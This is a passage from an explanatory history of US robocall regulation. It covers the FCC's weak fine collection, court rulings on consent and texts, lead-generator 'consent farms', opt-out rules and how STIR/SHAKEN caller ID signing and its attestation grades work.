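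In another case settled in 2024, a phone company accused of helping to place billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty. The government suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

The Justice Department also collected nothing in 2022 or the first eleven months of 2023 on the fines that the FCC had referred. The newest annual report, published in December 2025, covers collections only through 2024. Commsrisk accuses the FCC of delaying these figures to hide how seldom it punishes anyone. That motive is hard to prove, but the FCC did delay the figures. Its December 2024 report left out that year's data, although earlier editions had included data through November.

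### What a fine costs a robocaller

The expected penalty, d in the earlier formula, depends on how much of a fine the government is likely to collect. At the 2015 to 2019 collection rate of about 0.003%, the Sumco fine of 5.8 cents a call shrinks to about two millionths of a dollar, or less than $10,000 for all 5.19 billion calls.

The illustrative robocall campaign in the first part of this history earned 0.9 cents a call before any penalty. To remove that profit with a fine of 5.8 cents a call, the government would have to collect about 16% of the fine. If an AI voice agent did the human closer's work at half the price, the profit would rise to 1.4 cents a call and the government would have to collect 24%. Even the FTC's 8% collection rate would be too low in both cases.

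This calculation is crude. The collection rate applies only to callers the FCC has already fined, and it fined just eight in five years, so the risk of an FCC fine is even smaller for a caller it has not yet noticed. But the FTC, the states and private individuals can sue the same caller, which raises the total expected penalty. The 0.003% is also an average, and a caller with a house and a business in Florida has more to lose than one with a shell company in Panama.

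A bigger fine would not necessarily help, because raising a fine has no effect once it exceeds everything the caller owns. The bank records that the FCC describes in the Sumco case show payments mostly in the tens of thousands of dollars. The largest sum it mentions is just over $1.5 million, which one company in the group paid another over about ten months. The group may have had much more money elsewhere, but nothing in those records suggests that it had $300 million.

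### Why nobody has to pay an FCC fine

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FCC may impose fines without a jury, because the fines do not oblige anyone to pay.

The case, *FCC v. AT&T*, concerned customers' location data, not robocalls. In 2024 the FCC fined four mobile phone companies, including AT&T ($57 million) and Verizon ($47 million), for failing to protect that data. The companies paid, then argued in court that the fines violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 ruling that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house hearings. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, but two others upheld the other companies' fines.

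Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, distinguished the two agencies by what happens when somebody refuses to pay. The securities regulator could take money from a person's wages. The FCC has no comparable power, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. A company that receives an FCC fine may do nothing, or it may pay and appeal, in which case judges review the order without a jury and largely accept the FCC's account of the facts.

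If a company does nothing after the FCC orders it to pay a fine, the Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue. The department must prove the whole case from the beginning, to a jury if the company wants one, and the FCC's findings carry no weight. In the meantime the company owes no interest and faces no penalty for refusing to pay. The FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

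Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment. He dissented because he would have refunded the companies' money, since they had honestly believed they had to pay.

Robocallers were ignoring FCC fines long before this ruling, so it probably makes little difference to them. It could matter more to established phone companies, which have usually paid or settled. Few had ever refused to pay and waited for the government to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). A company that does so can now dispute both the facts and the FCC's reading of the law, whereas some lower courts had let it dispute only the facts.

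Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises phone companies, still considers the ruling a victory for the FCC. The agency can put a company through a long investigation and publish damaging findings, and many companies will settle to avoid that. The threat gives the FCC leverage over a company that cares about its reputation and expects to deal with the agency for years, but not over one that exists only on paper.

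The five-year limit has already passed for at least four of the ten robocall fines the FCC has referred, including Abramovich's. If the Justice Department did not sue in time, it can no longer collect them. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC when it fined Sumco, asked Congress to let the agency go to court itself. A Senate bill introduced in 2023 would have allowed this whenever the Justice Department failed to act within a set period. That would help with cases the department neglects, but the FCC would still need lawyers to prove each one to a jury, and it still could not collect from a caller who has vanished or has no money.

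### Do the fines achieve anything else?

A fine can be useful even if nobody pays it, because the investigation identifies the people behind the calls and other authorities can use the evidence to ban them from telemarketing, freeze their money or prosecute them. Calls about car warranties fell by 99% during the Sumco case, as Rosenworcel pointed out in a statement accompanying the fine (FCC, 2023). The drop came after the FCC told phone companies in July 2022 to stop carrying the calls, and the agency did not propose the fine until December of that year.

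The record on bans is discouraging. Cox had been under a court-ordered ban since 2013. Its terms allowed FTC investigators to pose as someone else to check whether Cox was still telemarketing, according to Commsrisk. Jones was given a ban and a $2.7 million penalty in 2017, yet the warranty scheme was under way by July 2018. A Texas court permanently banned Spiller, of Rising Eagle, in March 2023. A year later, eight state attorneys general went back to court, alleging that Spiller had broken the ban.

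Bans still have some value. The FCC used the earlier cases against Cox and Jones as proof that they knew the rules and had broken them deliberately. A court can also punish someone for defying its order, which is a more serious threat than an FCC fine that the person may lawfully ignore. But somebody first has to notice that the banned person is back in business, and shell companies and borrowed names make that difficult.

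Freezing a caller's money works best when the caller doesn't expect it, but the law requires the FCC to announce a proposed fine and allow time for a reply. The companies in the Sumco case learned of the proposed fine in December 2022. The FCC confirmed it in August 2023 and referred it to the Justice Department in September, so anyone who wanted to move money abroad had nine months to do it. A court would have had to order an asset freeze, preferably before the FCC announced the proposed fine.

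Prosecution is a stronger threat than a fine, since a caller with no money can still go to prison. The TRACED Act requires the FCC to give the attorney general evidence of deliberate and repeated robocall fraud, but it is unclear how often this evidence leads to prosecution. Commsrisk counts one referral in 2024. The FCC reports that it "coordinated" with the Justice Department on eight matters that year but doesn't give the results.

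At least one robocaller fined by the FCC has also been indicted. In November 2022 a federal grand jury in Utah charged Thomas Dorsher and others over a scheme that placed robocalls to toll-free numbers. The FCC fined Dorsher and three companies $116 million in September 2023. The charges can hardly have resulted from the final fine, since they came ten months before it, and the FCC describes the criminal case as independent of its own.

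The best argument for fines is that they restrain companies with something to lose. A lawyer quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* article made this point, and the early Do Not Call cases support it. AT&T, for example, paid its penalty and had good reason to avoid another.

The Sumco scheme also involved companies of this kind. The sellers of vehicle service contracts paid the callers for each interested person, and at least one seller was a Florida company with a written contract. The FCC did not include the sellers in the case, although the Florida company would have been far easier to find than the callers and more likely to have money.

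## 2012 to 2026: How consent was stretched, sold and narrowed

The car-warranty sellers paid for interested listeners, but many other sellers buy records of people agreeing to sales calls. These records became more valuable in 2012, when the FCC began requiring written consent for most automated sales calls.

### What the 2012 rule required

The 1991 Act requires "prior express consent" for recorded and artificial-voice calls but does not define it. For sales calls, the FCC's 2012 rule requires a signed agreement that includes the phone number and clearly authorises the seller to send advertising by autodialler or with an artificial or recorded voice. A conspicuous notice must explain this to the person signing. Electronic signatures count, so ticking a box on a web page can be enough. Informational calls, such as a bank's fraud alerts, need only express consent, which people can give orally.

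With its 2012 rule, the FCC wanted to reduce unexpected calls and avoid the confusion that arose when telemarketers asked for permission over the phone, according to its 2024 court filing, *Opposition to Motion for Stay Pending Review*. But the rule did not specify who had to collect the agreement or how many sellers one signature could cover.

Two Supreme Court decisions then changed which calls needed consent. In 2015 Congress had exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants, who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones without consent, argued that this exemption favoured one kind of speech over another and made the whole ban on such calls unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court struck down the exemption but kept the ban. The consultants still needed consent for their calls, and government debt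 collectors now needed it too.

*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) narrowed the ban. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received texts about attempts to log in to one. He argued that Facebook's system was an autodialler because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an autodialler must store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The Congressional Research Service still gives this definition in 2026.

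Most sellers contact a list of likely customers rather than random numbers, so after the 2021 decision the autodialler ban mostly no longer covered their texts or calls from their human staff. The Do Not Call Registry still applied. Calls with a recorded or artificial voice need consent whatever equipment dials them, so the decision did little to help operators of AI voice agents.

### How one consent reaches thousands of sellers

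Suppose a driver uses a website to compare car insurance prices. The driver types in a name, a phone number and some details about the car, and ticks a box agreeing to automated calls from the site's "marketing partners". The partners' names are on a linked page.

The website belongs to a lead generator, a firm that collects and sells people's contact details and consents. Its software matches the driver with companies that offer what the driver wants, and the firm sells those companies the driver's details, known as a lead. It may also sell the lead to an aggregator, which combines leads from many websites and resells them to sellers or other aggregators, as Judge Branch explained in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025). Some weeks later, a company the driver has never heard of may call with a recorded message about consolidating loans. That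 company may honestly believe that the driver agreed to the call.

The lists of partners can be very long. The FCC found an insurance website that linked to a page naming 8,423 entities, and another site with 2,247 partners. If just 1% of the companies on the longer list called, a person who consented would hear from 84 of them. Urth Access, which made robocalls about student loans, relied on consents that people had given on websites about other subjects. A separate website listed more than 5,000 possible callers.

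The 2012 rule did not require anyone to check that the person ticking the consent box owned the phone number. A lead generator's form, unlike sign-up for the Do Not Call Registry, need not ask for confirmation, so a prankster who enters somebody else's number creates the same record as a person who wants a quote. Because written permission overrides the Registry, that record could appear to cancel the number owner's registration.

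### The FTC's cases against "consent farms"

In July 2023 the FTC and more than 100 state and federal law enforcers announced a joint campaign against illegal telemarketing. One of the FTC's cases was against Fluent, a New York company that advertised job interviews and free rewards. According to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's description of the complaint, the jobs did not exist and the rewards were almost impossible to get. Nearly a million people a day gave Fluent their details and supposedly agreed to sales calls.

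The FTC alleged that Fluent sold more than 620 million leads, or more than two for every adult in the United States. Fluent settled for $2.5 million, about 0.4 cents per lead, which is probably less than even a very cheap lead sold for.

A second FTC complaint, against Viceroy Media Solutions, concerned 46,562,557 leads, according to TCPAWorld (2023), a law firm's blog that is openly partisan about telemarketing cases. Some larger companies also appear in the complaint, but the FTC did not sue them. TCPAWorld guesses that this was because they had told Viceroy, in contracts and e-mails, to obtain consent. If so, those instructions protected the companies without making the consents any more genuine.

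Response Tree ran at least 50 websites that tricked people into giving their details, which it sold as mortgage leads, according to the complaint summarised in National Law Review's *FTC Reaches $7 Million Settlement Over Response Tree's "Consent Farm" Sites*. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports that the government suspended the $7 million penalty. The settlement still banned the defendants from making recorded calls and from selling people's information as leads, so it probably put them out of business.

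The FTC also said that telemarketers had to get consent directly from the person they called and could not simply rely on a lead generator's word, according to CBS News' *"Consent farms" enabled billions of illegal robocalls, feds say*. On that view, even an honest comparison website could not pass on consent to recorded sales calls. But Fluent and Response Tree settled, so neither case led to a ruling on whether the FTC was right.

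### One seller at a time

In December 2023, the FCC tried to solve the problem with a rule limiting each consent to one named seller. A comparison site could still offer several insurers, but the driver would have to tick a separate box for each. The calls would also have to be "logically and topically associated" with the website, so consent given on a car-loan site would not cover calls about loan consolidation.

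The FCC estimated that unwanted and illegal calls caused at least $13.5 billion in harm a year, and it said lead generators contributed significantly. The estimate covers all of these calls, not only those from leads, so it doesn't show how much the rule would have saved. The agency accepted that comparison sites could be useful, but noted that nobody had produced specific evidence that the rule would stop people from comparing prices.

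The Insurance Marketing Coalition, whose members include lead generators and the companies that buy from them, challenged the rule. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, struck down both parts on January 24, 2025, three days before the rule was originally due to take effect. The FCC had just postponed it for a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule*.

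Branch wrote that Congress's instruction to "implement" the consent requirement did not let the FCC alter it. In ordinary law, people give express consent when they clearly and unmistakably agree to something in advance, and they can do this for several companies at once. Earlier courts had accepted consent to calls or faxes from a company's unnamed affiliates. The FCC's lawyer agreed that, without the new rule, the Act would let someone arranging calls from mortgage companies also accept calls from a home repair business. The rule therefore cancelled some consents that the Act recognised, and the court held that good policy could not justify this.

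The FCC and the court could both be right, because the FCC's evidence was mostly about what people usually understand when they tick a box, while the court asked whether anyone could knowingly agree to calls from several companies. The court did not approve of hidden lists either, and called the facts of the Urth Access case "particularly egregious". Consent still depends heavily on the facts of each case, but somebody now has to prove, website by website, that people did not understand what they were signing. The one-seller rule would have replaced much of that argument with a simple check of whether the seller had its own box. The Do Not Call Registry had benefited from a similarly simple test.

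Insurance Journal's *Insurance Group Touts Major Victory Over FCC Rule* (2025) noted that the outcome was mixed for insurance agencies. They could keep using leads to call people, but would probably receive more sales calls themselves, on lines they had to keep open for policyholders.

The FCC then stopped defending its rule. The National Consumers League and four small business owners, represented by Public Justice, asked to join the case and seek a rehearing, according to the group's page *Insurance Marketing Coalition LTD v. the Federal Communications Commission*. Attorneys general from more than half the states also urged the court to reconsider. The ruling stood, and the FCC's formal repeal of the rule took effect in August 2025.

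### Courts stop following the FCC

For years, both sides in private lawsuits often treated the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 Act as effectively binding, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*. But in June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about fax advertising, that trial courts must interpret the Act for themselves. The FCC had decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, which greatly reduced the number of people who could join the lawsuit. The Supreme Court's ruling helped the plaintiffs, but courts soon used the same freedom to rule for businesses.

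In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the written-consent requirement. Radley Bradford had given a mobile number to a pest-control company when signing up for its service. The company later left recorded messages offering to schedule a "renewal inspection", and Bradford renewed the service four times before suing over the calls. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) consulted a 1990 law dictionary and found that express consent could be spoken or written. Congress had not distinguished sales calls from other calls, so the FCC could not require written consent for sales calls alone.

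Bradford was a poor test of the rule's purpose because it involved an existing customer calling back a company the customer had chosen, not a stranger whose number had passed through three aggregators. But the reasoning covers both situations. It also brings back the problem that led the FCC to require written consent, since a telemarketer can claim that someone said yes during a call and that person may remember it differently.

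The 2012 rule remains in the FCC's regulations, and courts elsewhere may still follow it. The FTC's written-consent rule from 2009 also still applies, but private individuals can sue under it only if they have lost more than $50,000.

In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that texts are not "telephone calls" under the part of the Act that lets people sue over repeated calls that break the do-not-call rules. The plaintiffs said they had received texts advertising home sleep tests after joining the Do Not Call Registry or replying "STOP". The court reasoned that when Congress passed the Act in 1991, a telephone was a device for reproducing sound, and texts make no sound. It also noted that nearby parts of the Act use a broader term, "telephone solicitation", as Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not 'Telephone Calls' Under Key TCPA Provision*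 (2026) explains.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Four other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit in January 2026, have treated texts as calls. Indiana and Wisconsin have their own laws against sales texts to people on state do-not-call lists. But in all three states, *Duguid* and *Steidinger* together leave many people with no federal claim over texts sent from a stored list. Neither decision removes the right to sue over an unwanted call from an AI voice agent.

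### How people withdraw consent

In 2015 the FCC decided that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable way and that callers could not insist on a particular method. In 2024 it made this a formal rule. It listed words such as "stop" and "quit" that callers must recognise in a text, and gave callers ten business days to honour a request.

The 2024 rule also had a "revoke all" provision. If a person opted out of one kind of automated message, the caller would have to stop every kind that needed consent. A bank customer who opted out of payment reminders might stop getting appointment reminders too. Banks and utilities objected, and the National Consumer Law Center, a group that usually argues for tighter robocall rules, agreed that the provision should change. The FCC delayed it until April 2026 and then until January 31, 2027, according to Kelley Drye's *Important "Robocall" Regulatory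 Updates* (2026).

Other proposals that the FCC considered in October 2025 worried consumer groups more. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued that opting out was one of the few ways people could stop unwanted calls without suing or getting government help. The FCC dropped a plan that would have ended the right to tell telemarketers and robocallers to "stop calling", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers to "stop calling"*.

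The FCC released its replacement for "revoke all", order FCC 26-67, on October 1, 2026, and it took effect on November 25. Callers may now apply an opt-out from one category of informational message only to that category. An opt-out from a marketing call still ends all automated marketing from that caller. The order also reverses the 2015 policy by letting callers choose an exclusive opt-out method, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). The method can be a key press or voice command during the call, a standard word sent by text, or a website or phone number. Callers must clearly announce it in the call or text, and can then ignore requests that arrive any other way.

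Recorded sales calls are an exception and must still offer an automated opt-out during the call, according to a September draft of the order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

Businesses wanted to name one exclusive opt-out method because their staff had to read and interpret unusual requests. The National Consumer Law Center accepted the idea as long as the method was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. This is reasonable for a system that recognises only "stop", but makes less sense for an AI voice agent that can understand "please don't ring me again". A clinic that uses an agent for appointment reminders and names a website as its only opt-out method could lawfully ignore that request.

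The FCC is still considering whether to shorten the ten-day limit to seven business days and whether to make callers offer a way to stop everything at once. Neither change would help much when several companies have bought the same lead. The driver in the earlier example could authorise 8,423 callers with one tick but would have to withdraw consent from each one separately. People had the same problem with the company-by-company lists of the 1990s.

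### Whom private lawsuits reach

People who sue under the 1991 Act don't have to prove that they lost money, and lawyers can combine many people's claims in a class action. At $500 to $1,500 a violation, 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a company $5 million to $15 million.

Cooley, a law firm that advises businesses, argues that these sums and the cost of a trial push companies to settle even meritless cases. Skadden lawyers McTigue, Slawe and colleagues (2026) describe a recent "wave" of do-not-call lawsuits over texts and expect *Steidinger* to reduce it. One business commenter told the FCC that some people deliberately ignore simple opt-out instructions and reply with ambiguous phrases, "thereby manufacturing lawsuits". This may well happen, though the accusation comes from companies that would benefit from fewer lawsuits.

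Another dispute concerns the ban on sales calls and texts before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. In March 2025 the Ecommerce Innovation Alliance, a business group, asked the FCC to confirm that people who had agreed in writing to receive messages could not sue over their timing. It also complained that companies cannot reliably tell a mobile user's local time. The National Consumer Law Center and its allies replied that the rules were clear and that courts should settle such disputes, according to Gryphon AI's *Regulatory Report August 2026* (2026).

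The businesses have a point that damages can be disproportionate, since a company that texts a willing customer at 9:05 p.m. can face the same minimum as one that ignores the Registry altogether. But agencies bring few cases, and private lawsuits do not depend on the Justice Department having time to collect a fine. People can also sue over do-not-call violations committed "on behalf of" a company, so a seller cannot always avoid liability by hiring someone else to make the calls.

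If a solvent company has a one-in-10,000 chance of paying $500 for each unlawful call, its expected penalty is five cents a call, many times the cost of dialling. For a shell company abroad, the chance of paying may be close to zero. Private lawsuits therefore put the most pressure on sellers with money, including those that buy leads. These sellers can change suppliers, insist on better records or stop buying leads, so the lawsuits can affect the lead trade even though they seldom reach the worst callers.

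### What a consent record can prove

A record from a web form shows that someone, or some software, entered a phone number and ticked a box, but not who did it or what they understood. A buyer at the end of a chain of aggregators often cannot find out, and may prefer not to ask, because a record that looks valid is useful in court.

Consent is much easier to verify when the seller collects it directly. A customer who asks a pharmacy for automated refill offers knows who will call, and the pharmacy knows the customer. Companies that buy consents can check an FCC database to see whether a number may have been reassigned since a given date. This helps them avoid calling the new owner, but they can't use it to verify that the previous owner ever agreed to the calls.

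AI voice agents could make doubtful consents more profitable. Suppose one person in 500 on an old list of leads would buy, at a profit of $100. Each call brings in 20 cents on average, so a human call costing 60 cents loses money. If an AI voice agent sold equally well at ten cents a call, the seller would gain ten cents a call. Sellers would then have a reason to call leads they used to throw away, and the 2012 rule sets no expiry date for consent.

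A confirmation text sent to the phone before the first sales call would expose many false entries, but it would not identify people who had ticked the box without reading it. Congress could also pass the one-seller rule. The Eleventh Circuit struck the rule down because the FCC lacked the authority to adopt it, and did not decide whether the rule violated the First Amendment.

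## 2018 to 2026: Signing caller IDs

False caller IDs had made robocallers hard to find, so in 2018 the American phone industry set up a system for checking caller IDs. The company that puts a call on the network adds a digital signature to the caller ID, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after its two sets of standards. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited), from an internet engineering group, covers how to sign a caller ID. SHAKEN, from the telecoms standards body ATIS and the SIP Forum, covers how phone companies should use the signatures.

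### How a call gets its signature

When a home-warranty firm places a call over the internet, its phone company sends the next phone company a short request to set up the call. This request is called a SIP INVITE, after the Session Initiation Protocol that most internet calls use. It contains the number the firm is calling and the number to display as the caller ID. Before sending it, the phone company's software writes a small record of the call, known as a PASSporT, signs the record and puts it in the message's Identity header.

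The table sets out an invented PASSporT. In a real call, software encodes the fields as one long string of characters.

| Part | Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | typ | passport | The kind of token |
| Header | ppt | shaken | The version that phone companies use, which includes a grade |
| Header | alg | ES256 | The method of signing |
| Header | x5u | (an internet address) | Where to find the signing company's certificate |
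| Payload | attest | A | The signing company's grade for the call |
| Payload | orig | 12025550142 | The caller's number |
| Payload | dest | 12125550187 | The number called |
| Payload | iat | 1796137200 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: 10 a.m. in New York on December 1, 2026 |
| Payload | origid | 7f9c2e4a-3b1d-4c8e-9a52-6d0e8b7c1f34 | A code that helps the signing company find where the call came from |
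| Signature | | (a string of characters) | The result of signing the header and payload |

To make the signature, the software first runs the header and payload through a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different number. The software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signing company should have:

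signature = Sign(private key, hash(header + payload))

The company's certificate contains a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

The terminating provider downloads the certificate and confirms that an approved authority issued it and that it is still valid. It then recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and compares the numbers and time in the token with those of the call. The check fails if a company along the way has changed the caller's number. It also fails if someone copies the token onto a different call, unless that call is between the same two numbers and made within about a minute.

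A signature leaves this information readable and shows whether anyone has altered it, so every company that handles the call can see who is phoning whom. The FCC's May 2026 notice incorrectly describes the first company as "encrypting" the information, which would hide it, and the last one as decrypting it.

The signature also cannot stop a company from deleting the whole token. The call then arrives unsigned, as many legitimate calls do.

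### What the three grades mean

The signing company chooses the grade, or attestation. According to the FCC, a company may give an A (full attestation) only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network.
- It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer.
- It has established a verified association between the customer and the number displayed.

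A company gives a B (partial attestation) when it put the call on the network and can identify the customer but has not verified the customer's link to the number. It must give a C (gateway attestation) when it has no relationship with the caller, such as when a call arrives from abroad. The standard also allows a C whenever a company cannot justify an A or a B, but industry guidance gives a C from an originating provider as an example of a wrong grade.

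If the warranty firm rents its numbers and buys its calls from the same company, that company can find both services in its own records and give the calls an A. If the firm rents its numbers elsewhere, the company carrying its calls should normally give them a B. If the firm moves its call centre to Manila and uses a phone company there, an American gateway provider would usually sign the calls with a C.

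A valid signature proves that somebody with the signing company's private key vouched for the call at a certain time, and that nobody has altered the signed details since. Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, argue that this authenticates the phone company and not the caller ID, because the link between the caller and the number depends on the company's word. They are right about the cryptography, but the company's word is still useful if it has checked its own records.

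Even a correct A grade does not show that the caller is honest, because a fraudster who rents a number is entitled to display it. The grade does not indicate the call's purpose, and no standard field records whether the voice belongs to a person, a recording or an AI. Signing also does not identify the caller to the person who answers, as the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) points out. Verified caller names need a separate system.

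In 2024, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden and displayed a false number. The A was wrong because of the number, not the imitated voice. The same recording could have correctly received an A if the caller had displayed a number it had the right to use.

### Who can sign, and who loses the right

An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the policies. It selects a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which decides which phone companies qualify and gives each of those a credential called a service provider code token. The phone company presents this credential to a Certification Authority, one of 11 approved firms as of April 2026, and receives a signing certificate. A company that loses its credential cannot renew its certificates when they expire.

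To qualify, a phone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and a listing in the FCC's register of robocall plans. The FCC now considers these conditions too weak because none of them tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business. In 2026 most companies pay about $27 in fees for every million dollars of revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500.

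More than 1,900 companies were taking part at the end of 2025, including more than 550 that had joined that year, according to STI-GA (2026). Most of the newcomers joined between June and September. From September 18, the FCC required companies with a duty to sign calls to use their own certificates. Many had previously used someone else's. Companies based abroad can take part as long as they sign only calls from US numbers.

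Companies do lose their credentials, mostly for administrative reasons. In 2025 the Policy Administrator revoked 99 credentials for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, then restored 60 of them once the companies had paid or sent the data. Seven more companies faced revocation because the FCC had deleted them from its register. The FCC had ordered more than 2,000 deletions, but STI-GA says it moved cautiously because some of the companies had a second listing or quickly filed a new one.

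That caution is reasonable for a company with a lapsed form, but STI-GA has been just as cautious with companies that give wrong grades. It told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative except over fees or revenue data. It said it had approached some companies after complaints about their grades, and they had corrected the problem before losing their credentials or soon afterwards. As far as the FCC knows, no Certification Authority has been suspended or removed.

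Wang and colleagues see a conflict of interest in this arrangement because some of the companies that helped design the system later became Certification Authorities and now collect fees from everyone else. The FCC worries that a Certification Authority might be lenient with a phone company that has the same owner. STI-GA's August 2025 conflict-of-interest policy covers the Policy Administrator's ties to such companies, but not ties between Certification Authorities and the phone companies they serve.

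### From voluntary scheme to legal duty

The FCC had planned to require signing if the largest phone companies did not adopt it by the end of 2019. The TRACED Act, passed that December, gave the agency 18 months to require it. The FCC (2020) issued its first order the following spring and later extended the requirement to more companies.

| Date | Who had to start signing calls on internet-based networks |
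|---|---|
| June 30, 2021 | Large phone companies |
| June 30, 2022 | Small companies without their own network facilities |
| June 30, 2023 | Small companies with their own facilities, and gateway providers |
| December 31, 2023 | Intermediate providers that receive an unsigned call directly from the originating provider |

Small phone companies originally had until 2023 to start signing caller IDs. The FCC made the deadline a year earlier for those without their own facilities, because it found that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

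None of these deadlines applied to older networks that do not use the Internet Protocol (IP). Companies running those networks had to take "reasonable measures" instead, according to the FCC's *Caller ID Authentication Implementation Progress* (2021). They could comply by upgrading the network or by helping to develop a way to authenticate calls on the old one.

### How many calls arrive signed

In 2025, 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, were signed, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers, according to TNS (2026). TNS analyses more than 1.5 billion call events a day from over 500 operators, but it also sells a service that moves small carriers onto IP networks, a move its press release recommends.

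The largest carriers seem to have stopped improving. TNS (2025) put their figure at 86% for the previous year, and TNS's *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* (2025) put it at 84% for the first half of 2025.

TransNexus, which sells signing software, publishes monthly figures for calls that reach hundreds of its customers. In February 2026, 1,557 other companies signed calls that reached those customers, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). By August, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). In 2023, Wang and colleagues cited industry data showing that only 15% to 24% of calls arrived with valid signatures, even though companies were signing nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls.

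The August figures also show how useful the grades are. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade | Share of all graded robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The three grades cover only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the difference between that and 54.8%. With that caveat, a call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. The grade therefore helps identify robocalls, but it is not enough to act on alone. A phone company that blocked every call with a C would stop 45% of the graded robocalls, but 92 of every 100 calls it blocked would not be robocalls. It would also let through every robocall with an A, and there are many of these because so many calls get an A.

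In the 2023 data, about a quarter of calls signed with a B and a third of those signed with a C were robocalls. Both shares have since fallen substantially. Some of the decline may be due to many ordinary companies starting to sign their calls, which would lower the share of robocalls without reducing their number.

### Where the signatures get lost

Older phone networks set up calls with SS7, a system designed in the 1970s that cannot carry a PASSporT. If a call goes from an IP network to an older one and back, the equipment at the first junction drops the token, and the equipment at the second cannot restore it. Even on IP networks, according to *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*, a company typically ends the incoming call and starts a new one to apply its own routing and billing. This often removes the token too.

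A call is more likely to lose its signature when it passes through more companies. Suppose every call starts with a signature and each handover preserves it 90% of the time. A call that passes through four companies has three handovers, so 73% of signatures would survive. With nine companies, 43% would. The large carriers do well partly because they can hand calls directly to one another.

Canada also requires signing and has the same problem. Its telecoms regulator, the CRTC (2025), noted that some phone companies were only beginning to sign calls because they were only now converting their old networks. In the United States, TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight groups that blamed non-IP links in their comments to the FCC on the system, and five that blamed undeserved A grades.

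A robocaller can exploit this by choosing a route that includes an old link. It can also use a SIM box, a device that holds many mobile SIM cards and places calls through them. These calls start inside a mobile carrier's own network and look like ordinary customers' calls, so according to TNS they can receive an A.

### Why bad calls get good grades

The caller pays the company that grades its calls. If the company honestly grades a call B, other companies might label or block it, and the caller might then move to a less careful competitor. The SHAKEN standard lets each company decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. Its designers expected companies with lax standards to get a bad reputation and other companies to treat their calls with suspicion.

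In its May 2026 notice, the FCC collects several groups' estimates of how often this fails. In the best-known estimate, the ten companies with the worst robocall records in TransNexus's data gave an A to 89.4% of their calls. TransUnion, which sells caller ID products, submitted that figure to the FCC. By August 2026 the share had fallen to 71%, though the ten companies may have changed.

These percentages are less damning than they look, because they cover all the calls the ten companies signed, including legitimate ones. Some of the robocalls may also have been correctly given an A, since robocallers can use real numbers, as the car-warranty group did.

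The American Bankers Association and its allies looked at 12,900 calls that displayed numbers belonging to 47 banks, shops and healthcare companies without permission. More than half were signed with an A or a B. Any A was wrong, but a B could be correct, because a provider that gives a B doesn't vouch for the caller's right to use the number.

The clearest evidence comes from TNS, which examined calls made from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. None of these calls qualified for an A, but some of the largest carriers still gave one to about 8% of theirs, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%. The largest carriers have little to gain from helping robocallers, so the 8% suggests that carelessness is part of the problem.

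There are also innocent explanations. A company that signs calls for a reseller, or for a customer whose numbers came from somebody else, may have to guess or accept the customer's assurance. The FCC seems undecided about the main cause. It blames a lack of clear criteria in one paragraph of the notice and dishonest phone companies in the next.

### Has signing reduced robocalls?

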